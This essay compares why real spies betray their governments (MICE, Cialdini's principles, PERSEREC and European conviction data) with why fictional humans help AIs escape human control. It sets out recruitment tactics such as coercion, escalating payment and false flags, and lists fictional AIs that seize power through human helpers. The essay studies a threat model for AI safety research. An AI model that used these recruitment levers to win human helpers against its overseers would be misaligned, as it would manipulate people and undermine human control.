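# Why fictional humans help AI, compared with why real spies spy

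## What are the four recruitment motives, and how do intelligence services use them?

Intelligence services depend on people who betray the government or organisation that trusts them, and for decades intelligence officers have sorted the motives for such betrayal into four categories: money, ideology, coercion and ego. Stories about artificial intelligence contain a similar figure, the person who helps a machine escape human control or carry out its aims. The question here is whether these helpers, in novels, films, television and plays, act for the same reasons as real spies. It matters because some of the scenarios that worry AI researchers involve a misaligned system, one pursuing aims its makers did not intend, that needs people to help it, and most people have met such helpers only in fiction. No published study appears to make this comparison.

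The person who recruits and directs a spy is called a handler, or a case officer at the CIA. Intelligence services call the spy an "agent", but that word now also refers to software that acts on its own, so "recruit" is a clearer term for the spy.

### Money, ideology, coercion, ego

The initials of the four motives spell MICE. In *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Burkett expects the average CIA officer to recite them when asked why people spy, and to think of money first. Money as a motive covers greed but also, according to *The Psychology of Espionage* (Charney and Irvin, 2016), the parent who needs school fees and the spouse who needs to pay for an operation. Pyotr Popov, a lieutenant colonel in Soviet military intelligence (the GRU), sold secrets to the Americans in Vienna in 1953 because he was keeping both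 a wife and a mistress. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer close to bankruptcy, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1985 and eventually earned an estimated $2.7 million.

Ideology means acting on a belief about how the world ought to be. Ana Montes, a senior analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba for more than 16 years without a Cuban salary. Kim Philby, who rose high in Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, worked unpaid for the Soviet Union for decades. Burkett says that CIA recruiters truly respect only spies who act from belief, and that spy-catchers fear these spies more than those who do it for money. The KGB officer Oleg Gordievsky also ruled out payment when he agreed to help MI6, because he wanted to act "out of ideological conviction, not for gain", according to The Moscow Times (2019).

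Coercion, which some writers call compromise, uses blackmail or another threat to make the recruit spy to escape exposure or punishment. In 1983 the FBI learned that Sergei Motorin, a KGB major at the Soviet embassy in Washington, had been in an accident while out with a prostitute. It then watched him try to swap his official allowance of vodka and cigars for stereo equipment. Motorin was married, and embassy rules forbade the barter. The FBI used both incidents to coerce him into spying.

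Ego includes vanity, the wish for recognition and resentment at not getting it, though in some versions of the MICE acronym the E stands for excitement. Petkus (2010), in *Ethics of Human Intelligence Operations*, describes Oleg Penkovsky, a GRU colonel whose career had stalled because his father had been an anti-communist officer in the Russian civil war. Penkovsky offered to spy for the West and called himself a soldier for freedom. He also asked his handlers for a general's commission in the US Army and a photograph of himself in American uniform.

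Burkett puts Penkovsky under ideology instead. Such disagreements are typical because most recruits have more than one motive. In Engelsberg Ideas' *The art of agent-running*, the retired CIA officer Marc Polymeropoulos, who still finds the schema useful, writes that several of the letters usually applied to a single operation. Taylor and Snow (1997), in *Cold War Spies*, collected the cases of 139 Americans charged with spying. They kept money (the most common motive) and ideology, but replaced coercion and ego with disgruntlement and ingratiation, meaning spying to please a friend, a lover or someone else whose approval one wants. Disgruntlement fits easily under ego. Charney and Irvin put ingratiation there too, although it has no obvious place in MICE.

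### Where the mnemonic comes from

Nobody has established who coined the acronym MICE. Charney and Irvin say the schema "appears" to have been first used in the 1988 memoir of Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who defected to the United States in 1979, though they suspect that people already thought in those terms. Petkus calls the origin uncertain and repeats the writer Leo D. Carl's claim that the KGB itself used the acronym. ChinaFile credits the FBI, and Vatnik Soup's *MICE* (2023), a social-media thread, credits the CIA, but neither cites a document.

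Six years before his memoir, Levchenko (1982) answered a congressman's question about recruitment in *Soviet Active Measures*, the transcript of a public hearing before the intelligence committee of the US House of Representatives. He did not use the acronym. He said ideology was losing its force, since few people in the free world were truly pro-Soviet any more. KGB officers looked for politicians furious about some government policy, or for a man who had bought a house he could not afford. Sometimes they spent months only building a friendship. He dismissed blackmail as a "goofy" habit of the 1950s. His testimony covers most of MICE, along with friendship, which MICE omits, so it supports the view that KGB officers thought this way, but it does not settle whether they had the acronym.

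### The recruitment cycle

Officers use the schema inside a routine that the CIA teaches as a cycle. Burkett gives it six steps.

1. Spotting: the officer looks for people who could supply what analysts or policymakers want to know.
2. Assessing: the officer checks whether the person really has access to it, and begins to work out what moves the person and where the weak points lie.
3. Developing: the officer builds a relationship, learns more, and sees how the person responds to a first request for information.
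4. Recruiting: the officer asks for a commitment to spy.
5. Handling: the officer trains the recruit, sets tasks and collects the results at secret meetings.
6. Handing over: another officer takes charge of the recruit, or the service ends the contact.

Intelligence services use MICE mainly in the second step, as a checklist for finding a vulnerability, and in the fourth, to choose a pitch. The sixth step, handing the recruit over to another officer, is often the hardest, because the bond that made the recruitment possible can make the handover fail. One recruit told Polymeropoulos, "really I am spying for you, not the US government."

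Walk-ins, who offer to spy without being approached, upset the usual order of recruitment. The service doesn't have to spot them, and the officer has to assess them in a hurry. Petkus warns that a walk-in may be a plant from the other side, or mentally ill. Ames, Penkovsky and Robert Hanssen, an FBI man who spied for Moscow, were all walk-ins.

An officer can also use a false-flag recruitment, pretending to represent a different country, employer or cause. The recruit is then unwitting, meaning mistaken about whom the work serves. Petkus reports that the KGB recruited people who believed they were helping Israel. A recruit who acts from conviction may end up giving secrets to the enemies of the cause he meant to serve. Levchenko described a milder version from his own work in Tokyo. He told one recruit that a Soviet magazine, *New Times*, paid for contributions to a confidential newsletter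 for the leadership in Moscow, which did not exist. The man knew that he was writing for Soviet readers but not that he was working for the KGB. Levchenko said that many prominent people wanted such a "fig leaf" and would have ended the conversation if anyone had named the real employer.

### Motives and levers

MICE mixes a recruit's motives with the methods a handler uses to keep control. Coercion is the clearest example, because it is something the handler does, while the recruit's own motive is fear or shame.

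Money is harder to identify as a motive. Taylor and Snow say that intelligence officers learn to introduce payment as early as they can, whatever the recruit's original motive. A signed receipt makes the arrangement look like a contract. A recruit who acts from belief or revenge can stop when the belief or anger fades, so the officer has less hold over him. Gordievsky set MI6 several conditions, including that he would not be paid, but The Moscow Times notes that none of them held over the years. Evidence of payment therefore shows that a service had a way to control a recruit, but money may not have been his motive.

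Sometimes the two coincide. During the Second World War Elyesa Bazna, valet to the British ambassador in Ankara, sold the ambassador's papers to Germany under the code name Cicero. Petkus quotes Bazna's handler, L. C. Moyzisch, who described deliberately counting out the banknotes, which were forged, slowly and feeling his power over Bazna grow as he did so. In other cases the outward signs mislead. Heinz Felfe, a former Nazi security officer, seemed very unlikely to work for Moscow, but the East German and Soviet services saw that he hated the British and Americans for firebombing Dresden, his home town. He came to run the West German service's counterintelligence against the Soviet Union while spying for the Soviets.

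### Burkett's case against the schema

Burkett thinks MICE is no longer useful. He mainly objects that, because all four letters describe a weakness, officers who believe in it look for weaknesses and end up treating recruits as damaged people to be controlled.

Burkett contrasts this with the training of the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the wartime forerunner of the CIA. Its list of advice for recruiters ended with an order, in capital letters, not to try to buy people. The comparison is not quite fair, since OSS officers were often recruiting people whose countries were under enemy occupation, and patriotism was a large part of the recruits' motivation. But Burkett also quotes Christopher Felix, a post-war operations officer, who saw American colleagues cut off a recruit's funds to enforce discipline. The recruit was reduced to a pensioner, and the information often became unreliable.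 Coercion works even worse, because people who spy under threat are angry and do just enough to avoid punishment. CIA training discourages it for that reason, and because a resentful recruit in a foreign city may turn on the officer. Levchenko, on the Soviet side, said that few people could sign a pledge to the KGB under blackmail and still sleep at night.

Burkett's main example is the Ames case, which involved more than money. Ames went to the Soviet embassy intending to make a single sale, asking $50,000 for the names of some CIA sources whom he suspected of really working for the Soviets. Victor Cherkashin, the KGB's head of counterintelligence there, paid him. Ames was now compromised and easy to threaten, but Cherkashin told him that the KGB's one concern was his safety and that it would play by any rules he chose. He then asked how the KGB could protect Ames without knowing who inside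 it might report him to the CIA. Ames wrote down virtually every source that the CIA had in the Soviet Union. This dialogue comes from Cherkashin's memoir, and he had reasons to make himself look skilful. Ames later confirmed the outcome, though, telling an interviewer that the KGB had rounded up the people he had named and shot some of them.

Burkett concludes that money and fear of exposure together cannot explain the second half of that meeting. He proposes replacing MICE with RASCLS, six principles of influence from the psychologist Robert Cialdini.

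- Reciprocation: people feel bound to return a favour, so an officer helps with a visa, or always brings something to eat and drink.
- Authority: people defer to those who seem powerful. The OSS told its recruiters to suggest from the start that a strong and well-organised body stood behind them.
- Scarcity makes an offer look better. An officer may hint that his superiors will end the relationship unless they soon see proof of its value.
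- Commitment and consistency: having agreed to something small, people agree to larger things in order to stay true to themselves. The traditional first request is for an office telephone directory.
- Liking: Popov's handler, George Kisevalter, reminded him strongly of his elder brother, who had opposed the Soviet regime.
- Social proof: people look to others to learn what is normal, so the officer mentions that other partners have brought out documents in just this way.

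On this reading, Popov, who had a wife and a mistress, also spied because Kisevalter felt like family and shared his anger at what the Soviet state had done to the peasants.

RASCLS describes Cherkashin's afternoon well, but it is less convincing as a replacement for MICE. Its six principles help explain how a handler turns one sale into nine years of spying, but they do little to explain why Ames, rather than a colleague, walked into the embassy. Burkett's evidence is also thinner than he suggests. The experiments behind Cialdini's principles tested how ordinary people respond to ordinary requests. One of Cialdini's own illustrations is a Boy Scout who failed to sell him a five-dollar circus ticket and then sold him two chocolate bars. Burkett applies the principles to famous spies after the event, and he does not compare officers who use them with officers who do not.

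### Private failure, crisis and opportunity

The question RASCLS leaves open is a psychological one. David Charney, a psychiatrist who joined the defence teams of several American spies, including Hanssen, interviewed them at length. He concluded that the decision to spy comes from "an intolerable sense of personal failure, as privately defined by that person". In his account, spying is a drastic act that restores the person's sense of worth, at least for a while. He divides a spy's life into ten stages, from early sensitising experiences through crisis, recruitment, remorse and a long active career to arrest and brooding in prison.

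Irvin, Charney's co-author, compares money and ideology to a car, which lets a driver speed but isn't the reason he wants to. In this account, a spy who takes money wants the feeling of success it brings, and one who spies for ideology wants to feel righteous. That leaves ego and coercion as the separate motives in MICE, since Irvin concedes that being blackmailed doesn't raise a spy's self-esteem and probably lowers it.

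Irvin mainly argues that if money or belief were enough, everyone with access to secrets would be open to recruitment, and almost nobody is. This is a fair objection, but it also applies to Charney's theory. Most people with a security clearance have failed at something that mattered to them, and almost none of them spy, as Irvin himself notes. The words "as privately defined" also make the theory hard to refute, because a spy who seemed successful to everyone around him can still count as a failure.

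Wilder (2017), in *The Psychology of Espionage*, argues that people start to spy when they have a dysfunctional personality, an acute personal crisis, and an easy opportunity, which includes a buyer as well as access to secrets. William Kampiles, a young CIA employee, had all three. He had wanted to be a case officer, but the agency made him a watch officer. Wilder describes him as immature and says he expected reality to fit his daydreams. His crisis came when the CIA refused to transfer him and he was in danger of losing his job. His opportunity was a top secret satellite manual that he could carry out of the building, and Soviet officials in Athens who would take it. He sold it to them in 1978 for $3,000, hoping that the CIA would be impressed and send him back to the Soviets as a double agent.

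In Wilder's account, handlers can make the opportunity to spy look better than it is by presenting themselves as safe and generous patrons. They can also find a troubled person and quietly make the crisis worse, which she calls "ripening". Handlers can therefore help create the motive they later exploit.

Her account covers spies who act for themselves and leaves out those, like Gordievsky, who think spying is their duty. It also can't identify spies in advance, because most people who show the warning signs never betray anyone. The FBI arrested 20 spies in 1984 and 1985, its two peak years, while more than 1.2 million Americans held active top secret clearances in 2015. Researchers can study only the spies who were caught, and some spies have studied those cases too. The arrest of Ames in 1994 prompted Jim Nicholson, another CIA officer, to start selling secrets to the Russians. He was sure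 he would hide it better than Ames had, but the FBI arrested him two years later.

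## Why did real spies and insiders do it?

The fullest public count of spies and their motives comes from PERSEREC, a research centre the US Defense Department founded after the FBI caught John Walker in 1985. Walker, a former US Navy radioman, had passed secrets to the Soviet Union for about 20 years. The centre studies how people with access to secrets come to betray them, and it still keeps a database of American spies. In *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, Herbig (2017) analysed the 209 people in the database, who began spying in those years.

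### Money and divided loyalties

PERSEREC's staff worked mainly from newspapers, magazines, biographies and published case histories, and checked the classified files of several agencies for missing facts. Over the years, several coders used a detailed codebook to assign each person to categories so that researchers could count the cases. The database includes convicted spies, people who tried to spy and failed, and people who defected, killed themselves or struck a plea bargain, provided there was clear evidence against them.

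Because one person can have several motives, the coders ranked them. Herbig calls a motive strong if it was the person's only motive or the one the coders ranked first. The categories differ a little from MICE. The nearest match to ideology is "divided loyalties", a commitment to another country or cause that the person puts before the United States. Ego is divided into disgruntlement (resentment or disappointment, usually over treatment at work), thrills and recognition. Ingratiation, which Taylor and Snow also counted, has its own category.

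Herbig groups the spies by when they started: 68 before 1980, 74 in the 1980s and 67 from 1990 onwards. The table shows how many people had each strong motive in each period. The last two columns cover all three periods. The final column includes motives that the coders ranked lower, so its percentages add up to more than 100.

| Motive | Strong motive, began 1947–79 | Strong motive, began 1980–89 | Strong motive, began 1990–2015 | Strong motive, all 209 | Motive of any strength, all 209 |
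|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 | 102 (49%) | 136 (65%) |
| Divided loyalties | 15 | 13 | 24 | 52 (25%) | 65 (31%) |
| Disgruntlement | 12 | 5 | 10 | 27 (13%) | 59 (28%) |
| Ingratiation | 5 | 7 | 7 | 19 (9%) | 40 (19%) |
| Coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 (2%) | 11 (5%) |
| Thrills | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 (1%) | 25 (12%) |
| Recognition | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 (1%) | 27 (13%) |

Money was a strong motive for about half of these spies and played some part for two-thirds. Disgruntlement, thrills and recognition usually accompanied other motives. Only 11 people in nearly 70 years spied purely out of disgruntlement, but it contributed to 59 cases.

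The share of spies for whom money was the strong motive rose from 44% among those who began before 1980 to 63% among those who began in the 1980s, then fell to 37% among those who began later. The 1980s peak came largely from young enlisted servicemen who offered secrets for quick cash and were bad at it. The authorities caught 39% of that decade's spies before they had passed anything on.

By contrast, divided loyalties rose from 18% in the 1980s to 35% afterwards, almost level with money. Herbig gives three reasons. Travel and the internet make it easier to keep up ties abroad, more people with such ties now hold sensitive jobs, and PERSEREC began counting more kinds of offence. The additions include leaks to the press, breaches of export controls, theft of trade secrets and acting as an unregistered agent of a foreign government. Classic espionage, meaning passing controlled defence information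 to a foreign government, fell from 95% of cases in the 1980s to 78% afterwards. The wider count probably explains some of the rise in divided loyalties, since someone who works quietly for a foreign government for years is presumably more attached to it than a sailor who telephones an embassy to ask for money. Immigration doesn't explain all of the rise either, because 13 of the 30 recent spies with some divided loyalty were born in the United States.

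The fall in money as a motive is also proportionally smaller than one of Herbig's own summaries suggests. The summary gives a fall from 45% in the 1980s to 28% in the recent group, but these are shares of all the motives that coders recorded. The coders recorded more motives per person over time, from about 1.5 before 1980 to 2 since 1990. Counted by person, money played some part for 78% of those who began spying in the 1980s and 55% of those who began later. Counting by person also makes the growth of the minor motives look larger. Ingratiation rose from 9% of spies before 1980 to 33% since 1990, and the desire for recognition rose from 3% to 27%. The coders may have found more motives in recent cases simply because they had more to read.

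Coercion was never a common motive, and it later almost disappeared. It was the strong motive for five people who began spying before 1980 and for nobody who began later, and a weaker one for two people in the 1980s and two since. Herbig explains that blackmailers had relied on threats to harm relatives living under communist rule in Eastern Europe or to expose someone as homosexual. The fall of the Berlin Wall removed the first threat, and growing social acceptance weakened the second.

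This can't be the whole explanation, because the drop appears among people who started spying in the 1980s, mostly before the Berlin Wall fell. Levchenko was calling blackmail an outdated habit as early as 1982, and if Burkett is right that coerced recruits do as little as they can, handlers had their own reasons to stop using it. Chance could also have played a part, since there were only five strong cases to begin with.

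### Volunteers, friends and unpaid spies

At least half of the spies in the database volunteered in every period, and about 60% of those who began after 1990 did, whereas spy stories often start with a recruiter who picks out a target. The most common way to volunteer was to phone or walk into a foreign embassy, although the press had widely reported that the FBI watches embassies.

Some volunteers served a cause instead of a government. Hassan Abujihaad, a signalman on a US destroyer, ordered videos from a jihadist website in London and then sent it enthusiastic emails about the effect of terrorism on his officers. British police later found a disk at the home of the site's founder that contained the planned route of Abujihaad's battle group to the Persian Gulf, with notes on the ships' weak points. A US court sentenced Abujihaad to ten years in prison for disclosing the plan.

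Recruiters are often people the spy already knows. Of the 27 recruited spies who began after 1990, foreign intelligence services recruited 16, friends eight and relatives three. Friends and relatives account for about 40% of these recruitments, up from 21% before 1980.

It can be hard to tell a friend from an intelligence service, as Herbig's longest case history shows. Tai Shen Kuo, a New Orleans businessman who had come from Taiwan as a student, collected information for a Chinese official by cultivating people he met socially. One was a neighbour at his country club, James Fondren, a retired Air Force officer whose new consulting business had no clients. Kuo paid him $800 to $1,500 each for "opinion papers", which he said were for a friend in Hong Kong, and kept buying them after Fondren went back to work for the Defense Department.

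At a party Kuo met Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst who hoped for a lucrative job after he left the government. Kuo took him to restaurants and to Las Vegas, paid for his gambling, and promised him a partnership in a defence consultancy. He also told Bergersen that the information was going to Taiwan, and Bergersen believed this false flag. Herbig puts money first among Bergersen's motives, then ingratiation with a generous friend and the hope of recognition and a better career. All three depended on the friendship, so a stranger from the Chinese embassy would have struggled to appeal to any of them.

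People who spy to please someone usually say that they were helping. Nathaniel Nicholson was helping his father Jim, a CIA officer imprisoned for spying. Donald Keyser, a US official, thought he was helping his lover with research for her degree, but she worked for a foreign intelligence service. Spies with divided loyalties say this too. Ben-Ami Kadish, an engineer at a US Army arsenal in New Jersey, took classified documents home between 1979 and 1985 so that an Israeli official could photograph them in his basement. He took no money, and told the judge he thought he "was helping the state of Israel" without harming the United States. Herbig observes that it is more comfortable to have helped than to have betrayed. That is a reason to treat such statements with caution, though they may still be true.

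Herbig also reports that 68% of the spies since 1990 received no payment (34 of the 50 whose payment is known, in a group of 67). This does not show that most of them did not care about money. Across all three periods, the authorities intercepted about half of the unpaid spies (46 of 94) before they could deliver anything and collect the money. Another 24 acted from conviction and did not ask for any. Leaving out the 46 who were intercepted, 78 of the remaining 126 received money, or about three in five.

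The sums were mostly modest. Only four people, including Walker and Ames, made a million dollars or more, and none of them began after 1990. Herbig calls espionage "a loser's game". Many of the spies who were never paid had done it for money, and they went to prison.

### Spies in Europe

Outside the United States, *Spies Among Us* (2026), a Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI) report by Elina Elveborg Lindskog, Anna Lioufas and Anna Wagman Kåring, examined 70 people convicted of espionage in 20 European countries between 2008 and 2024. The researchers combined open sources with interviews of prosecutors and journalists, according to Nordic Defence Sector. Russia was behind 47 of the cases. The spies' motives were mainly economic incentives, ideology, pressure and dissatisfaction with an employer, much as in the Cold War. The researchers match these motives to MICE, according to Science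 Norway's *How spies are recruited in Europe*.

More than half of the 70 received money. An unofficial summary of the report by Breached.company puts the number at 41. But accepting money does not always mean that money was the motive. When an Estonian court convicted Viatcheslav Morozov, an academic who had worked for the GRU, the prosecution had evidence that he took a fee. The Estonian Internal Security Service's *The court convicted Viatcheslav Morozov of intelligence activity* states that money was not his motive, because the sums were insignificant. A researcher counting payments would still group him with the people who spied for pay.

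Ideology seems to matter more in some parts of Europe than in others. Tom Røseth, a Norwegian scholar of intelligence who did not work on the report, told Science Norway that money and the thrill of involvement are the main motives, and that Russia's political ideas now attract few people. According to the unofficial summary, however, Russian services appeal to ethnic Russians and Russian speakers in the Baltic states through shared history and a sense of grievance, while money and personal dissatisfaction are more common motives in Western Europe. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania account for 32 of the 70 convictions, so these small countries and their particular history strongly affect any European average.

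Coercion has also lasted longer in Europe than among the spies in the American database. FOI's researchers cite the case of Deniss Metsavas, an ethnic Russian officer in the Estonian army, who told his story to a reporter in Defense One's *The Making of a Russian Spy* (2019). In 2007, while visiting relatives in the Russian city of Smolensk, he spent the night with a woman he had met at a nightclub. The next day two men who said they were police officers showed him a statement in which she accused him of rape. They warned him that he could face 15 years in prison, then played him a video of him and the woman in bed. They said they could solve his problem if he cooperated. He signed their forms and went home.

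A year later, a man stopped Metsavas outside his mother's house in Tallinn and reminded him of his promise. At the first meeting in St Petersburg, his handlers asked questions that he could have answered from the internet and gave him a small sum for expenses. They also asked about his father's health and his mother's flower business, which he understood as a threat. Later they asked about the weapons that Estonia's allies, especially the United States, kept in the country. In 2013, having saved enough from a tour in Afghanistan to consider leaving the army, he told his handler that he wanted to stop. The handler revealed that Russian officers had already recruited Metsavas's father, a pro-Russian retiree who needed money for his wife's medical treatment. Metsavas kept spying until his arrest in 2018 and was sentenced to fifteen and a half years.

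This case counts against the view that coerced recruits are of little use, since he served for about a decade and did considerable damage. But the account is mostly his own, and he gave it with at least one Estonian security officer in the room. Blackmail is also the most sympathetic explanation he could offer. The reporter thought he had little to gain by lying, and the officials interviewed told the same story, although they wanted the publicity.

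Other European cases suggest that coercion still works when the handler's side holds power over the recruit or someone close to them. BuzzFeed News found that Russia's domestic security service, the FSB, recruited small-time smugglers on the Estonian border by threatening to prosecute them. Røseth says many people in Ukraine cooperate because they have family ties to Russia, or because they unknowingly did a task for Russian intelligence that handlers can now use against them. Most Americans at home are out of reach of a foreign police force, so Herbig's 2% is a poor guide to people who live near a hostile state or have to travel there. Herbig's database covers only American citizens, so the figure also leaves out foreigners such as Motorin, the KGB officer whom the FBI coerced in Washington.

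### Disposable recruits

Nearly half of FOI's 70 cases involved traditional insiders with authorised access to classified information, according to Holmgren's Swedish article on infiltration, *Infiltration av säkerhetskänslig verksamhet* (2026). The researchers also describe a newer type, the disposable recruit, whom handlers hire for one or a few errands, usually online and for small sums. Elveborg Lindskog told Nordic Defence Sector that the instigator doesn't care whether these recruits get caught, and she says in BB.LV's *Spies, just spies everywhere* (2026) that some don't know whom they are passing information to. Holmgren compares the arrangement to the gig economy, with social media and criminal networks distributing the jobs, and notes that some recruits think they are committing an ordinary crime.

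The best figures on such people come from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague and GLOBSEC in Bratislava, two research organisations that track Russian sabotage in Europe. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) updates their joint dataset to cover 151 incidents and 172 perpetrators between February 2022 and February 2026. About 95% of the perpetrators were ordinary people with no formal connection to Russian intelligence.

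Payment was by far the most important motive. Payments often started very small, for a simple task, and rose as the tasks became more serious. In some cases, the later tasks involved arson or explosives. The method resembles what Burkett calls commitment and consistency.

Many of the recruits were poor or in trouble. The largest group had roots in a former Soviet state. They were mostly Ukrainians, and were often refugees, unemployed or in debt. Some answered a message from an acquaintance who had stayed in occupied territory and now worked for the GRU. Eleven perpetrators were under 18, and recruiters sometimes presented the tasks to young people as a game. Forty-four had criminal records, and Russian handlers organised several operations through people in prison. Around half of the perpetrators travelled to the target country for the job and left immediately afterwards, and most of them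 were paid a few hundred euros.

Twenty-six of the 172 (15%) were clearly pro-Kremlin. ICCT calls them believers, and all but one knew that they were working for Russian intelligence and did so from conviction. They include a group led by Dylan Earl, which burned down a London warehouse that held military equipment for Ukraine. Most believers also took money. They received more than the others, often several thousand euros, perhaps because they were willing to attempt bigger attacks. ICCT also says that payment motivated all but one of the perpetrators with pro-Kremlin sympathies. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that they acted from conviction, unless they had both motives. A ranking of motives like Herbig's would have helped here.

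Sometimes the handlers exploited a belief that had nothing to do with Russia. After one arson attempt failed, they posted a reward in a white supremacist Telegram group, falsely claiming that people of colour lived in the house. Other Russian-backed channels posed as British right-wing extremists and offered £2,500 for burning a police vehicle and £100 for a video of vandalism against a mosque. Anyone who accepted may have acted from conviction, for money or both, but not from loyalty to Moscow. An unwitting recruit's motive can be worked out, but it doesn't show what they thought of their real employer.

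About 90% of the perpetrators acted with at least one other person, and friends played a crucial part in recruiting the young. Only a third of FOI's convicted spies worked with someone else. The difference is unsurprising, because stealing documents is easier to keep secret if nobody else knows, while burning down a warehouse takes a driver and a lookout.

"Disposable" may also be a little misleading. *Russia's low-level agents*, a separate study of 145 such agents between 2022 and 2025, finds that Russian services quite often reused them.

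The gap between this group and the Americans in Herbig's database, about half of whom spied mainly for money, is fairly simple to explain. People need less of a motive to do something that seems less wrong to them. A CIA officer who sells secrets betrays colleagues and a career, and needs a strong reason to do it. Someone who photographs a railway line for a stranger on Telegram may not feel that it is a betrayal, so a small payment is enough.

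### Insiders at companies

Employees who steal from or sabotage a company resemble spies in that they abuse access they were trusted with, though many have no handler. The standard collections of cases are less useful on motive than they first appear. CERT, a security research group at Carnegie Mellon University, gathered about 700 cases. According to Varonis' *Inside the World of Insider Threats, Part I*, its researchers analysed those that had gone to trial and sorted them into four groups: theft for financial gain, theft for business advantage, IT sabotage, and a miscellaneous group whose motives were sometimes unclear.

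Sabotage is an act that could come from revenge, ideology or a threat. *Insider Misuse of IT Systems*, from CPNI, the British government body that then advised on protecting infrastructure, also sorts insiders by what they did: helping outsiders break into a network, removing sensitive information, looking up records illegally, sabotage and fraud. Neither scheme can be compared directly with the American figures. But theft for business advantage has no obvious counterpart in the spy databases. These people take designs or source code to help them in a new job or a company of their own, so they don't need a buyer.

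The best-documented recent case at an AI company seems to fit this pattern. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he stole thousands of pages about AI technology for the benefit of China. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that he took the documents, which concerned AI chips, to build a start-up in China. He had told Chinese investors he could build a world-class supercomputer, according to ITPro's *Former Google engineer convicted of economic espionage*.

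The verdict establishes who stood to benefit, which is what separates economic espionage from ordinary theft of trade secrets, but it does not establish that patriotism motivated him. His statements to the investors point to commercial ambition and perhaps some desire for recognition. Coders working from the press reports would probably rank money first, but they could not rule out loyalty to China as a secondary motive.

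### Who is missing

These records cover only people who were caught, and the chance of being caught probably differs with the motive. Someone who offers secrets for sale at an embassy under FBI surveillance is easy to find, so the American database probably overrepresents amateurs who wanted money. A believer who wants no payment leaves no bank deposits to explain. Montes went uncaught for more than 16 years, and Walter and Gwendolyn Myers, a couple who spied for Cuba out of conviction, for about 30. The FBI did not arrest Kadish until 23 years after he stopped spying. If such people are harder to catch, the true share of spies with divided loyalties is higher than the 25% in Herbig's figures.

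The count of coerced spies could be biased in either direction. A person who reports a blackmail attempt to the security service never becomes a spy, and so is not counted. A prosecutor may also quietly drop a case against someone who acted under threat, and that person is not counted either.

Governments also decide which cases the public hears about. Most countries prefer to exchange captured spies quietly, according to Defense One, while Estonia announces its arrests and trials to deter Russia. That helps explain why a country of 1.3 million people accounts for 19 of FOI's 70 convictions. An earlier FOI study (2022) found 62 Europeans involved in publicly known cases between 2010 and 2021, of whom courts convicted 42. Michael Jonsson, who co-wrote it, called the total "the tip of an iceberg". Røseth points out that many espionage laws date from a time when the police almost had to catch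 a spy in the act, while handlers now use encrypted apps that leave little evidence. ICCT's dataset lags behind events because many sabotage cases become public only when the investigation ends.

The coding of motives is also uncertain. Herbig admits that ranking a person's motives from press reports, without interviews, is "subjective and inexact". She prefers evidence from the time of the crime because spies describe their past favorably once they are in custody, but for some spies only the later account exists. Ames told an interviewer that he wanted the money because it would show he "was not a failure". His account makes ego the motive, which fits Charney's theory of private failure but also sounds better than greed.

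Evidence from the time doesn't always settle what a spy's motive was. An FBI camera hidden in a rental car recorded Kuo tucking a bundle of folded bills into Bergersen's shirt pocket in return for a look at a classified report. On the recording, Bergersen worries that he will go to jail if anyone finds out. He later denied that money was his motive and blamed drink and gambling. The recording proves that he took the money and knew the risk, but it can't show whether he would have done the same for a stranger.

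## How can a fictional helper's motive be compared with a real spy's?

A novelist can show a character's motive by having him refuse one offer and accept another, whereas the FBI's film of Bergersen left the motive unclear. But nobody can interview a character or check a classified file on him, and the author may never have decided why he did it. Comparing the two kinds of evidence requires written rules that treat them as similarly as possible. The sample, rules and codes that follow are new, and no second coder has tested them yet.

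### Who counts as a helper

A helper is a person who, knowingly or not, carries out the aims of an AI that no human controls or helps an AI escape human control. Androids don't count, because the question is why people help. People who use a machine for their own ends don't count either, such as the industrialist in the film *Metropolis* who has a robot double made to mislead his workers. Someone who acts on a forged instruction does count, just as Bergersen counts as a spy in the American database despite the false flag.

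The sample has twenty entries from sixteen works. A group counts as one entry.

| Helper | Work | Part in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Case | *Neuromancer* (novel, 1984) | A hacker who works for an AI called Wintermute |
| Forbin | *Colossus* (novel, 1966; film, 1970) | The designer of a computer that takes control of nuclear weapons |
| Jerry Shaw; Rachel Holloman (two entries) | *Eagle Eye* (film, 2008) | Strangers whom a Pentagon computer directs by telephone |
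| Gragg; Mosely; Anderson (three entries) | *Daemon* (novel, 2006) | A hacker, a convict and a television journalist who serve a dead game designer's program |
| Cypher | *The Matrix* (film, 1999) | A rebel who betrays his crew to the machines |
| The Sect | *The Fall of Colossus* (novel, 1974) | People who worship Colossus |
| Goodlife | The Berserker stories (from 1963) | Humans who serve machines built to destroy all life |
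| Greer; Root (two entries) | *Person of Interest* (television, 2011–16) | The champions of two rival surveillance AIs |
| Gabriel | The last two *Mission: Impossible* films (2023, 2025) | The lieutenant of an AI called the Entity |
| Baltar | *Battlestar Galactica* (television, 2003–09) | A scientist who gives the enemy's machines a way into the defence network |
| The users of Mrs. Davis | *Mrs. Davis* (television, 2023) | People who run errands for an app |
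| Caleb | *Ex Machina* (film, 2014) | A programmer who helps an android escape |
| Helena | *R.U.R.* (play, 1920) | A campaigner for the robots |
| Cameron Walker | *Black Mirror*, "Plaything" (television, 2025) | A games reviewer who looks after digital creatures |
| The employees | *Avogadro Corp* (novel, 2011) | Staff who act on emails that a program has written |
| The Greys | *The Sarah Connor Chronicles* (television, 2008–09) | Humans who side with the machines |

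### The coding rules

1. Each entry gets one strong motive and any number of lesser ones. This copies the American database, where Herbig records 100 people with a single motive and 109 with several.
2. The evidence is what the character does and what the handler offers. A later speech doesn't count. Herbig has the same preference for evidence from the time, and a villain's speech in the last act is often only the author's way of explaining the plot.
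3. The strong motive is the one that moved the helper to begin.
4. Payment in kind counts as money.
5. An unwitting helper gets the motive for the task as he or she understands it.
6. A fifth code, "none", covers whatever the four letters miss, such as the wish to please or protect someone.

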